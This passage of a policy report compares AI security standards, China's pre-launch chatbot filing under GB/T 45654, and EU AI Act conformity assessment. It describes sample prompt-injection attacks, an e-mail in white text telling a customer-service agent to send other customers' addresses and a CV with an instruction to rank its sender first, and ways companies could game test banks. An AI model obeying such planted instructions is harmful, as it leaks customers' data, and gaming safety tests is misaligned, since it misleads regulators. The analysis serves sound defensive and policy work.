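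The development stage has the most provisions. Companies must keep an inventory of their models, data and connections, and separate training environments from the rest. They must also publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and prepare and test an incident plan. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes, which are digital fingerprints, for any model components they share, so recipients can check that nobody has altered them. An operator that chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing and share its reasons with users.

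ETSI accepts that a developer will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Its standard therefore requires developers to record where their public training data came from, and recommends noting the web address and date of collection. These records let a developer check whether its model was trained on a website that is later reported as poisoned, but they don't stop an attack.

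After deployment, operators must tell users how the system handles their data, where it is likely to fail and when a security update arrives. During maintenance, developers must supply patches where possible. The standard requires testing of every model before release, but only recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. Companies must securely delete the data and configuration details of any system they retire.

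Of the standard's 23 recommendations, 11 fall under testing, monitoring and human oversight, the activities most likely to reveal that a system is insecure. A company can meet every requirement ("shall") in the standard without hiring an independent tester or analysing its own logs.

### The draft for high-risk systems

The draft prEN 18282 is narrower. JTC 21's Working Group 5 wrote it to support Article 15(5), the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, so it targets high-risk systems, although providers of other systems may use it. It leaves conventional security, such as protecting servers, to other standards. The free sample from iTeh Standards contains the scope, definitions and a detailed table of contents, but not the clauses that set out the requirements.

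According to the table of contents, a provider first describes the system's purpose, assets and operating conditions. It then identifies the system's weaknesses, followed by the attacks that could exploit them, and finally decides which of the resulting risks are relevant and which it can accept. For example, a recruitment tool that learns from past applications has a weakness because anyone can send in an application. The threat is that someone submits hundreds of fake ones to distort what the tool learns.

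The provider then chooses measures. For each of five problems (data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model), the draft has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. Controlling an attack here means limiting its consequences over time. In the recruitment example, the provider might verify applicants, look for clusters of near-identical CVs, stop retraining when it finds one, and return to an earlier version of the model.

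The draft is more than 50 pages long but covers threats to generative AI, including language models, in a single clause of about a page. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but a page is very little space for the most important attack on AI agents.

Another clause covers testing, with headings for poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and red-teaming. It also covers when to repeat the tests and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers, who can only send queries, from white-box attackers, who know the system's design and training data. A filter that stops the first kind may be useless against the second, so the assumption can decide the test's result.

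According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. But the clause on acceptance criteria shares a page with the clause on red-teaming and the start of the clause on documentation. That is hardly enough room to set thresholds for every attack and type of system, so the clause more likely describes how providers should set and justify their own thresholds.

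The introduction also allows a provider to use another measure where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it can justify this in its technical documentation. That is sensible because some defences are immature, but it may be hard to reconcile with the Commission's demand for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

### NIST's overlays and ISO/IEC 27090

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general security catalogue, and adds notes on how to apply them to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned use cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, following the September executive order. At that time, the newest overlay text on the project's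 page was an outline from January.

That outline (NIST, 2026) covers predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies. One of its two examples is a tool that screens CVs. NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The volume on agents is last in the planned order, although agents have spread quickly and can do more damage than a tool that only ranks applicants.

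The outline is more practical than its status suggests. Each sample control lists which attacks in NIST's taxonomy it addresses and at what stage it applies. For example, the control on access rights covers software agents as well as people, and NIST suggests giving each automated service its own account, limited to specific data. Another control comes close to a deployment gate. NIST expects organisations to deploy a model only if it meets "organization-defined quality metrics", which each organisation sets for itself.

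ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, its international guidance on AI security, on 14 October, four years after the security subcommittee, SC 27, began work on it. The standard applies to organisations of every size that develop or use AI. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on an independent specialist website, it covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. Each threat has about a page explaining what it is, what damage it could do and how to detect and reduce it. The standard sets no requirements, so auditors cannot certify a company against it.

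ISO27001security criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely ignoring accidents, design flaws and insiders. It also notes that the standard covers threats to an AI system's owner, not the use of AI to attack others. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, commissioned by the UK government, also puts misuse out of scope, though he expects measures such as access controls and monitoring to reduce it. A company that followed all these documents would still need separate tests for dual-use capabilities.

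### An agent that reads e-mail

Suppose a retailer builds a customer-service agent on another company's language model. The agent reads incoming e-mails, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends replies. An attacker could use indirect prompt injection by e-mailing a complaint about a late parcel and adding an instruction, in white text on a white background, to reply with the delivery addresses of the last fifty customers.

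Under ETSI's definitions, the retailer is an operator and also a developer, because it has adapted a model into a system. The company that made the model is a developer too.

The retailer must start with threat modelling, which means analysing the threats to its system, and must repeat the analysis whenever it adds a setting, such as the power to issue refunds. It must also manage the risk from functions it doesn't need. If the model can read images but the agent only has to handle text, the retailer could switch off image input so that attackers can't hide instructions in images. The model's developer must tell the retailer about threats it can't resolve, and prompt injection is an obvious candidate. The threat-modelling provision's examples of attacks to consider are data poisoning, model inversion (inferring sensitive training data from a model's answers) and membership inference. Prompt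 injection appears in the standard's introduction but in none of its 72 provisions, so a retailer that worked only from the examples could miss prompt injection, even though it may be the biggest threat to its system.

The standard requires that the agent get only the permissions it needs to function, and that someone assess the risk of each. The agent needs to see the order of the customer who is writing, but not other customers' orders. The retailer could restrict each lookup to orders from the sender's verified address and require an employee to approve large refunds. The white-text attack would then fail even if the model followed it, because the order system would reject the request. However, a careless retailer could still define the agent's function as "handling all customer enquiries" and give it access to the whole database.

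Both the model's developer and the retailer must test before release. A sensible test would be to send the agent several hundred e-mails with hidden instructions and count how often it follows them. Suppose it does so in 10 of 500 cases, or 2%. The retailer has met the requirement to test, but the standard has no threshold for deciding whether 2% is a pass. An attacker can send as many e-mails as he likes, and if each has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one in a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

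Finally, the retailer must log what the system and its users do, in enough detail to support an investigation. For this agent, the log should include the e-mail, the text passed to the model, each lookup or refund, and the reply. The retailer could then work out whose addresses had leaked. The standard recommends but does not require reading the logs to catch an attack under way, and it sets no period for keeping them.

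The other documents would add little. Customer service is not normally a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the retailer wouldn't have to meet Article 15, and NIST has not yet published its overlay for agents.

### Paperwork and pass marks

None of ETSI's 72 provisions sets a number that a system has to reach. Many of the requirements are to assess, document, train, test or communicate, and an auditor can check most of them by asking for a file. Reviews have no fixed frequency either, and Sotiropoulos explains that "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. Numerical pass marks exist elsewhere, for example in China's GB/T 45654, which sets minimum percentages for a chatbot's answers to test questions.

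Critics object that process standards certify paperwork. Two retailers could have the same threat model, test report and logging policy, even if one retailer's AI agent obeys a hidden instruction once in a thousand times and the other's once in five. Both would conform to EN 304 223, so a customer could not use their certificates to find the most important difference between them.

The usual reply is that fixed numbers quickly become outdated, and this has good technical support. Modern cryptography often uses algorithms that can be proven secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning methods. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. A defence that stopped 99% of last year's attacks could therefore offer little protection this year, yet a standard may take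 years to revise. Developers would also tune their systems to a published test. And the right number depends on the system. A 2% failure rate might be tolerable for an agent that only drafts replies for an employee to check, but not for one that sends money.

This is a good reason not to write a permanent threshold into a standard, but it doesn't justify having no measurement at all. A standard could fix the test method and let the threshold change. It could require a minimum number of attempts, testers who know the defences and adapt to them, and a failure rate that the company reports to its customers. It could also make the company declare the failure rate it will accept before it sees the result. Otherwise, the company could easily set an "organization-defined" metric at a level the model has already met.

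ETSI's specification TS 104 008 sets out a method for checking AI systems automatically and continuously because, ETSI (2026) argues, a one-off audit is no longer enough for systems that keep changing. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, helped to write the method. Its *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* describes how the method turns legal requirements into measurable criteria and monitors them continuously. This keeps test results up to date, but somebody still has to decide which results are good enough.

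The objection also applies to some provisions much more than others. A required test with no pass mark gives a buyer little assurance, but restricting an agent's access rights protects customers whatever the failure rate, because an agent can't leak orders it can't see. Nobody can yet prevent prompt injection reliably, so the retailer's customers probably gain more from the access restriction than they would from any pass mark the committee could have chosen.

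## China's security assessment and filing before launch

In China, a public chatbot has to reach the numerical pass marks set by GB/T 45654-2025, and a company normally has to satisfy the internet regulator before launching it. The company tests its own service, submits the results and lets officials try it. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed this filing, according to the regulator's latest notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

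The procedure is usually called a security assessment in English, but the Chinese word *anquan* means both security and safety. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of GB/T 45654 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly uses "safety" because the standard's drafters were thinking more about accidents than deliberate attacks. Most of the numerical tests measure the content of a chatbot's answers. They are a poor measure of how well the system resists hackers or how much it could help them.

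### Which services must file

The Interim Measures of 2023 apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires an assessment and filing only from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" (translation from AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The measures don't define that phrase, and officials seem to read it broadly. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, found that the phrase generally covered every public chatbot and image generator, and perhaps some products meant only for businesses.

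According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide for foreign companies, a company must file in full if it has developed, fine-tuned or independently deployed a model. An application that only calls a model already on the list of filed models needs a lighter registration with the provincial regulator. For example, a travel website could register a trip planner that sends questions to another company's filed model, but it would have to file in full if it fine-tuned that model itself.

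Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can train a model of any capability, and a bank can give its employees an assistant, without filing. A company can also launch abroad while it waits for a decision at home. The measures regulate services, so a developer that only publishes a model's weights for download arguably doesn't have to file either.

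The exemption makes sense if the aim is to control what the public reads, because a model that the public can't use has little influence on opinion. It is a poor fit for dual-use capabilities, because an agent that can break into computers could do so from its developer's own network, and a thief could copy the weights before launch.

Under Article 20, the regulator can have other agencies block a service provided from abroad if it breaks Chinese rules.

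### From finished model to filing number

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou has fine-tuned an openly available Chinese model and wants to offer it as a chatbot.

The start-up would typically begin with the algorithm filing, an older procedure from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The filing is largely a formality, and those rules give a company until ten working days after launch to complete it. Article 17 of the Interim Measures refers to the same rules, so going by the text alone, the start-up could apparently launch first and file later. In practice, the regulator built a second, much stricter procedure for generative AI. Bit Wise quotes a Chinese lawyer as saying that practice came first and formal law-making might follow.

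For the stricter procedure, the start-up assembles the user agreement, the rules for people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords, the test questions and a report on its own security assessment. That report alone runs to more than 100 pages, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*.

The start-up then creates test accounts for the provincial regulator. Officials, or possibly contractors working for them, question the chatbot before launch. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and the testers try again, sometimes for several rounds. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward the file to Beijing. The regulator has not published what its testers ask, though all the insiders expected them to focus on content.

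Once the national regulator accepts the filing, it adds the service to its public list. The start-up must then display the model's name and filing number prominently.

Review usually takes two to five months. A ChinaTalk writer collected estimates like this by posing as a student founder and messaging vendors who sell help with the filing. One vendor promised to write the documents in 15 working days and expected the review to take about four months. Vendors quoted prices from 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000). They profit from making the process sound difficult, but they also offer refunds after a rejection, which suggests that rejection is a real possibility. A failed application can delay a launch by up to a year, which would hurt a five-person company much more than Alibaba. Some cities, however, reserve subsidies for companies that have filed.

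The list of filed services has grown quickly. It had 748 services at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator added another 497 in the first ten months of 2026, including 133 in September and October, or more than two a day. By then, provincial offices had also registered 955 applications that call filed models, up from 435 at the end of 2025.

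ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) points out that these figures don't count models or companies. They also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the regulator lists only successful filings. A company that doesn't pass can keep revising its model, so there is no final failure to record. Bit Wise cites an estimate that only about 45% of China's 305 models had filed by May 2024, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public service.

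### What the standard tests

GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health |
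| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the company must examine a random sample. If more than 5% of the content falls under any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the company may not use the source. The company checks again after collection and then filters the remaining data. Finally, an assessor samples the filtered data to see whether the filters worked.

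This procedure can find a website full of pornography, but it is unlikely to detect data poisoned by a careful attacker. If someone poisoned one training example in 10,000, a random sample of 4,000 would contain at least one poisoned example only about 33% of the time (1 − 0.9999^4,000). Even then, the assessor might not recognise it, and a single bad example would not fail the data. The standard also requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, but it sets no required detection rate, and an assessor checks only the company's plans and records.

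The companion standard GB/T 45652 covers pre-training and fine-tuning data in more detail, and another, GB/T 45674, covers annotation, the labelling of examples by people or software. GB/T 45654 itself requires annotators to pass an assessment and bars anyone from reviewing their own work. It also requires a second person to approve every example used to teach a model safe behaviour.

To test the finished model, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums total 1,130, and the company chooses which risks the remaining 870 cover. The bank must include every language and type of content the service supports, and the company must update it at least once a month. The assessor draws 1,000 questions from the bank and counts the answers that contain none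 of the 31 risks.

Two more banks, each with at least 500 questions, test when the model refuses. One contains questions it should refuse, covering the first two groups of risks. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health.

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
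| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

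Using both refusal tests keeps a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse almost everything. Such a chatbot could pass the test of dangerous questions, but it would fail the test of questions it should answer. The second test counts only refusals, so an evasive or inaccurate answer would still count as an answer.

### What changed from the 2024 version

GB/T 45654 has the same pass marks, 31 risks and minimum question bank sizes as TC260-003, the technical document it replaced. This comparison uses CSET's translation of the older text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Digital Policy Alert dates the consultation on the new standard to May 2024, almost a year and a half before it took effect.

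Several tests became more thorough. An assessor now checks 4,000 items of each type of training data by hand, whereas the old minimum was 4,000 in total. Inspecting models for backdoors is new, and companies must now watch for data theft and adversarial inputs. Models that run on a phone need a built-in security module that reviews their output and keeps logs.

TC260 relaxed other provisions. The old document required anyone building on another company's foundation model to choose one that had completed the filing, and required companies to assess the supply of their chips and software. It also required them to act, for instance by suspending the service, against a user who entered illegal or harmful text three times in a row or five times in a day. Each company now sets its own limit for such entries. GB/T 45654 also drops the rule that three responsible managers, including the company's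 legal representative, must sign an in-house assessment, though the regulator can still ask for signatures in the filing itself.

The numbers in the table do not all have the same legal standing. The 90% pass mark for answers and the 5% limit for data sources are requirements in the main text. The other pass marks and all the sample sizes are in an appendix of reference methods. A company could in theory use a different method, but it would have to justify it to the officials who decide whether it can launch.

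### How much a 90% pass mark catches

Suppose a chatbot gives acceptable answers to a fixed share, *p*, of the questions an assessor might draw. In a random sample of 1,000 questions, the number of acceptable answers follows a binomial distribution with mean 1,000*p* and standard deviation √(1,000*p*(1 − *p*)). The chatbot passes if at least 900 answers are acceptable.

| True share of acceptable answers | Expected number in 1,000 | Standard deviation | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing two independent checks |
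|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 920 | 8.6 | About 99% | About 98% |
| 90% | 900 | 9.5 | About half | A little over a quarter |
| 88% | 880 | 10.3 | About 3% | Under 0.1% |

The last column assumes that the software judges answers the same way the human reviewers do. The calculation also assumes a very large question bank. If the assessor draws 1,000 questions from a bank of only 2,000, chance affects the result less and the test separates good services from bad ones even better.

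The test is statistically sound. A sample of 1,000 reliably distinguishes a chatbot that scores 88% from one that scores 92%, and a much worse chatbot has practically no chance of passing. The weaknesses are in how a company can use the test.

A company that fails can retest with a new sample of questions. A chatbot that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time has about a one in four chance of passing the human check at least once in ten attempts, even if nobody improves it. The company also writes the questions, and nothing in GB/T 45654 requires it to keep them out of training, so it could train the model on the answers. The regulator's tests through the trial accounts are a useful check on both problems, as long as officials use their own questions.

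The pass mark also applies to the average across all the risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions had 50 on terrorism, a model could answer all 50 unacceptably, answer 95% of the rest acceptably, and still score about 92.6%, which would almost certainly be enough to pass. Both refusal tests have the same flaw. One subject may make up only 4% of a 500-question bank, so a chatbot could refuse every question about Chinese history and still pass.

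A model can pass the assessment without any cheating and still give many bad answers. More than 700 million people in China used generative AI by June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million in six months* (2026). If one in a thousand of them asked one risky question a day, and 8% of the answers were unacceptable, the models would produce about 56,000 unacceptable answers daily. Users might see fewer, because the pass mark applies to a model's raw output and companies add filters afterwards. That rate may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but even one answer with usable instructions for making a nerve agent could be too many.

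### Cyberattacks and weapons

A clause in TC260-003 told companies to pay attention to the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, and to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It set no test for any of these risks, and GB/T 45654 omits the clause.

None of the 31 risks is specifically about hacking or weapons. A company could put questions about either under terrorism, national security or "other content prohibited by laws", but it doesn't have to. It could meet the national security minimum with 50 questions about insults to China's image. A list of questions also can't show whether an agent could carry out an attack, only whether a chatbot will explain one.

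TC260 addresses these dangers in a separate document, its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025. The framework warns that AI can make cyberattacks easier and spread knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also discusses the danger of losing control over advanced AI, and suggests grading risks by how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely. The framework is guidance that lists risks and countermeasures for developers and users. It has no question bank, sample size or pass mark, and companies don't need a certificate under it to launch.

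ChinaTalk reports that Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM-5.2, has said it uses services from the technology company NetEase to assess dangerous capabilities before deployment. But the regulator rarely emphasises weapons in its rules or enforcement, and officials have responded little to leading Chinese companies' poor results on tests of such risks. The questions officials ask models through their trial accounts are secret, so they may cover malware or poisons. There is no public evidence that officials have held back a model because it was too good at hacking or biology.

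### Labels and larger fines

Besides filing, providers of services offered to the public have had to label AI-generated content since 1 September 2025, under a set of labelling measures and the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025.

Some labels are meant for people to see or hear. A picture needs a visible notice with characters at least 5% as tall as the picture's shorter side, and a video needs a notice for at least two seconds at the start. An audio clip can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm of short and long tones that spells "AI" in Morse code. The provider also adds a machine-readable label to the file's metadata, with its own name or code and a content number. Social media platforms must look for this metadata and warn users about content that is, or may be, AI-generated.

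When a company files, it must include material on its labels, and GB/T 45654 makes correct labelling part of the assessment of a model's output. Labels help readers to recognise a fake video and investigators to trace it. They do not stop a model from writing malware, and someone who wants to deceive can strip out the metadata, although the labelling measures forbid this. In February 2026 the regulators acted against accounts that spread false information without AI labels, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the Chinese law firm Merits and Tree.

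Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added an article on AI. It commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and to strengthening ethics rules, risk monitoring and supervision. The article doesn't create a new test or require companies to get a licence.

The changes to penalties matter more to a chatbot company. The amended law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious failures, including failing to stop prohibited content when the consequences are especially grave. Because the Interim Measures take most of their penalties from existing laws such as this one, the fines can apply to generative AI services too. A large company could easily pay such a fine, but it would have more trouble coping with an order to suspend its service.

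A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Separate rules set deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents.

### Censorship and control over release

Bit Wise describes a disagreement among scholars about whether the filing is really a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, argued that officials had turned registration into something close to licensing by refusing to accept it until a model satisfied them.

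The evidence supports Sheehan's view for companies with their own models. These companies wait for months, change their models at officials' request and can't launch just by submitting a declaration. This is approval in the terms used for other countries' controls, although Article 17 calls it an assessment and a filing. Zhang's description may be more accurate for the 955 applications that call filed models, since these applications need only local registration.

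Critics see the system mainly as censorship. *A Red Flag*, an article in a Harvard law journal, describes a conflict between China's technological ambitions and the Communist Party's commitment to controlling information. The tests support this reading. To pass, a model must refuse questions in the political categories but answer some questions on official subjects such as the political system and heroic martyrs. According to ChinaTalk, officials also want to be sure that a chatbot won't call Taiwan an independent country or explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

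The assessment covers more than censorship. Nine of the 31 risks concern discrimination, and others concern privacy, defamation and copyright, which regulators elsewhere also worry about. But the political categories require the most keywords, at least 200 for each risk compared with at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The insiders also expected officials to look first at content, which suggests that a privacy problem is less likely to stop a launch than a wrong answer about Taiwan.

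The filing can also be read as a working release gate. Chinese officials regularly examine models before the public can use them, and they can keep a model off the market until they are satisfied. American testers can do this only by agreement with the developer. More than a thousand successful filings, and the competitive models that China's developers continue to release, show that such a procedure can operate on a large scale without stopping an industry. However, nobody can count the products that small companies abandoned because of the cost or the wait.

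How well the gate works, even for its main purpose, is less certain. After the first 40 or so approvals, The Decoder reported that an experiment had still led Chinese models into sensitive topics. Companies have had time to improve their filters since then. But officials accept more than two services a day, so they may not have much time to probe each one. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the regulator was already struggling with the number of filings.

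Both readings are correct, and adapting the procedure to other dangers would be easier than building a new one. Officials already have early access to models and can refuse to approve them. To hold back a dangerous hacking tool, they would also need testers who can measure what an agent does, a separate pass mark for each serious risk, and authority over models that a developer uses internally or publishes only as weights. The regulator could order the first two through the existing filing, but the third would require a change to Article 2.

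## The EU's conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act will require providers to complete a conformity assessment before they sell a high-risk AI system, which makes the assessment a deployment gate in the strict sense. As of early December 2026, no provider has to complete one yet. Most providers will examine their own product and sign a declaration. No official has to look at the product before it goes on sale, whereas Chinese officials try out a chatbot before it can launch.

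### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways for a system to become high-risk. The first concerns products that an outside body must assess under the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one.

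An AI system can also qualify as high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists particular uses, such as screening job applicants, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

The AI Act doesn't classify systems as high-risk based on how capable they are. A simple program that ranks CVs is high-risk, but a chatbot isn't high-risk just because it could help someone attack a power station. The Act addresses such dangers through separate duties for the largest general-purpose models.

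A provider can decide that its Annex III system is not high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory job, such as converting CVs into a single format. This exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating individual people. The provider must register the system and write down its reasons, which authorities can ask to see.

The Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI systems are meant to settle borderline cases but aren't binding. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

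*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) points out that, under the product route, AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the older product law already requires an outside assessment. Most custom-made medical devices don't need one, even in the higher risk classes. Custom-made diagnostic software could therefore contribute to a patient's death without counting as high-risk AI. The risk classes in the product laws don't account for how much AI might add to the danger.

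The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed this route further. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

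### A hiring tool, from first test to CE marking

Suppose a company in Lyon has built a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants for employers.

Under Article 9, the company must work out what could go wrong, including through foreseeable misuse, and reduce those risks. It must test the tool before sale against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, though it sets the thresholds itself. ETSI's baseline has no such rule.

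Article 10 requires training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The company must also look for bias. To find out whether the tool marks down applicants from an ethnic minority, the company may need to know which applicants belong to that minority, and data protection law tightly restricts the use of such information. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, allows it in exceptional cases if other data isn't enough. The company must limit access to the information and delete it after correcting the bias.

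The company must also compile a technical file that lets an authority assess the tool's compliance (Article 11), build in automatic logging (Article 12) and write instructions for employers (Article 13). Under Article 14, it must design the tool so that a recruiter can understand its limits and overrule a ranking. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The company also needs a quality management system under Article 17, with written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incident reports. Small companies may use simplified versions of the technical file and of some parts of the quality system.

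The company can then begin the assessment. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, an unofficial copy of the annex, lists three steps. The company checks that its quality system meets Article 17, examines the technical file to judge whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, and checks that the tool's design process and monitoring plan match the file. Annex VI doesn't require a new test, so the company can rely on existing results.

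If the company is satisfied that the tool meets the requirements, it signs an EU declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for the tool. It must keep the declaration and the file for ten years. Once it has added the CE marking, in digital form for software that customers use online, and registered itself and the tool in a public EU database, it can start selling the same day.

### What Article 15 requires

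A high-risk system must reach "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout its life, according to *Article 15*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act.

The provider must state the system's level of accuracy and the metric used to measure it in the instructions. An employer could then compare the accuracy of two hiring tools if both providers chose the same metric.

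Robustness means coping with unintended errors and faults. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to them, for example through backups. If it keeps learning after sale, the provider must also guard against feedback loops. For example, a hiring tool that learns from the people an employer hired on its advice could reinforce its own mistakes.

Article 15's cybersecurity requirement is that the system withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. An example is a job applicant who hides an instruction in his CV to rank him first. Where appropriate, the provider also needs measures against the five problems listed in the draft cybersecurity standard, such as data poisoning. Article 15 covers attacks on the system much better than misuse of it, because an employer who uses the tool as sold but for a bad purpose is not an unauthorised third party.

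Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on both robustness and cybersecurity. Words such as "appropriate" are vague, but they let one article cover both AI systems in lifts and hiring tools.

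The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software products, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. If a high-risk AI system falls under that act and meets its security requirements, it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers the Article 15 requirements. The European Parliament and Council copied this rule into the AI Act in 2026 to make it easier to find.

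The rule saves less work than it seems to, because it doesn't cover accuracy or robustness and helps with data poisoning only if the manufacturer's declaration addresses it. It also applies only to products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act. A camera with built-in face recognition is clearly covered, but a hiring tool that runs purely as a web service probably isn't, so the Lyon company would have to meet Article 15 directly.

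### When an outside body assesses the system

According to the European Commission's guide page *Article 43*, the conformity assessment route depends mainly on why a system is high-risk. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state designates to carry out outside assessments.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as hiring, exams and credit | The provider, whether or not standards exist |
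| Biometrics, harmonised standards or common specifications applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, standards missing or only partly applied, and no common specifications applied | A notified body |
| AI in a product under Annex I, Section A, such as a medical device | Whoever the product law requires, with the AI requirements added |

A remote biometric identification system compares people's faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. One example is a camera system that searches a stadium crowd for people on a list of banned fans. A phone that checks its owner's face doesn't count, because it only confirms a claimed identity. As the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes, the Act bans most real-time uses by police in public places, and a conformity assessment can't lift that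 ban.

The manufacturer must also ensure that the cameras' logs record details such as the time of each use and the database searched. It must normally ensure that two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The manufacturer may certify the cameras itself if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. EN 18286 alone isn't enough, because it covers only the quality system. If the remaining standards are late and the Commission writes no common specifications, every provider of such systems will need a notified body.

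Under Annex VII, the notified body first audits the manufacturer's quality system and then examines the technical file. It can look at the training and test data, ask for more tests, or run its own if the manufacturer's are unconvincing. It can demand access to the model only after other reasonable methods have failed. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to four years and carries out periodic audits. If it finds the training data inadequate, the manufacturer must retrain the system before applying again.

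Assessment by a notified body is approval in the same sense as China's filing, except that the manufacturer chooses and pays the body. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead.

The Omnibus made the Commission's AI Office the supervisor of most high-risk systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The Office is also responsible for any outside assessment these systems need before sale, but it must delegate that work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf.

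A notified body may assess only the kinds of AI for which it has been designated. The Omnibus added a list of codes for this purpose, with separate codes for remote biometric identification, systems that process images and video, and emerging technologies such as agents. Bodies that already assess medical devices or lifts can assess the AI in them if their existing designation shows that they meet certain requirements of the AI Act, such as independence. These bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

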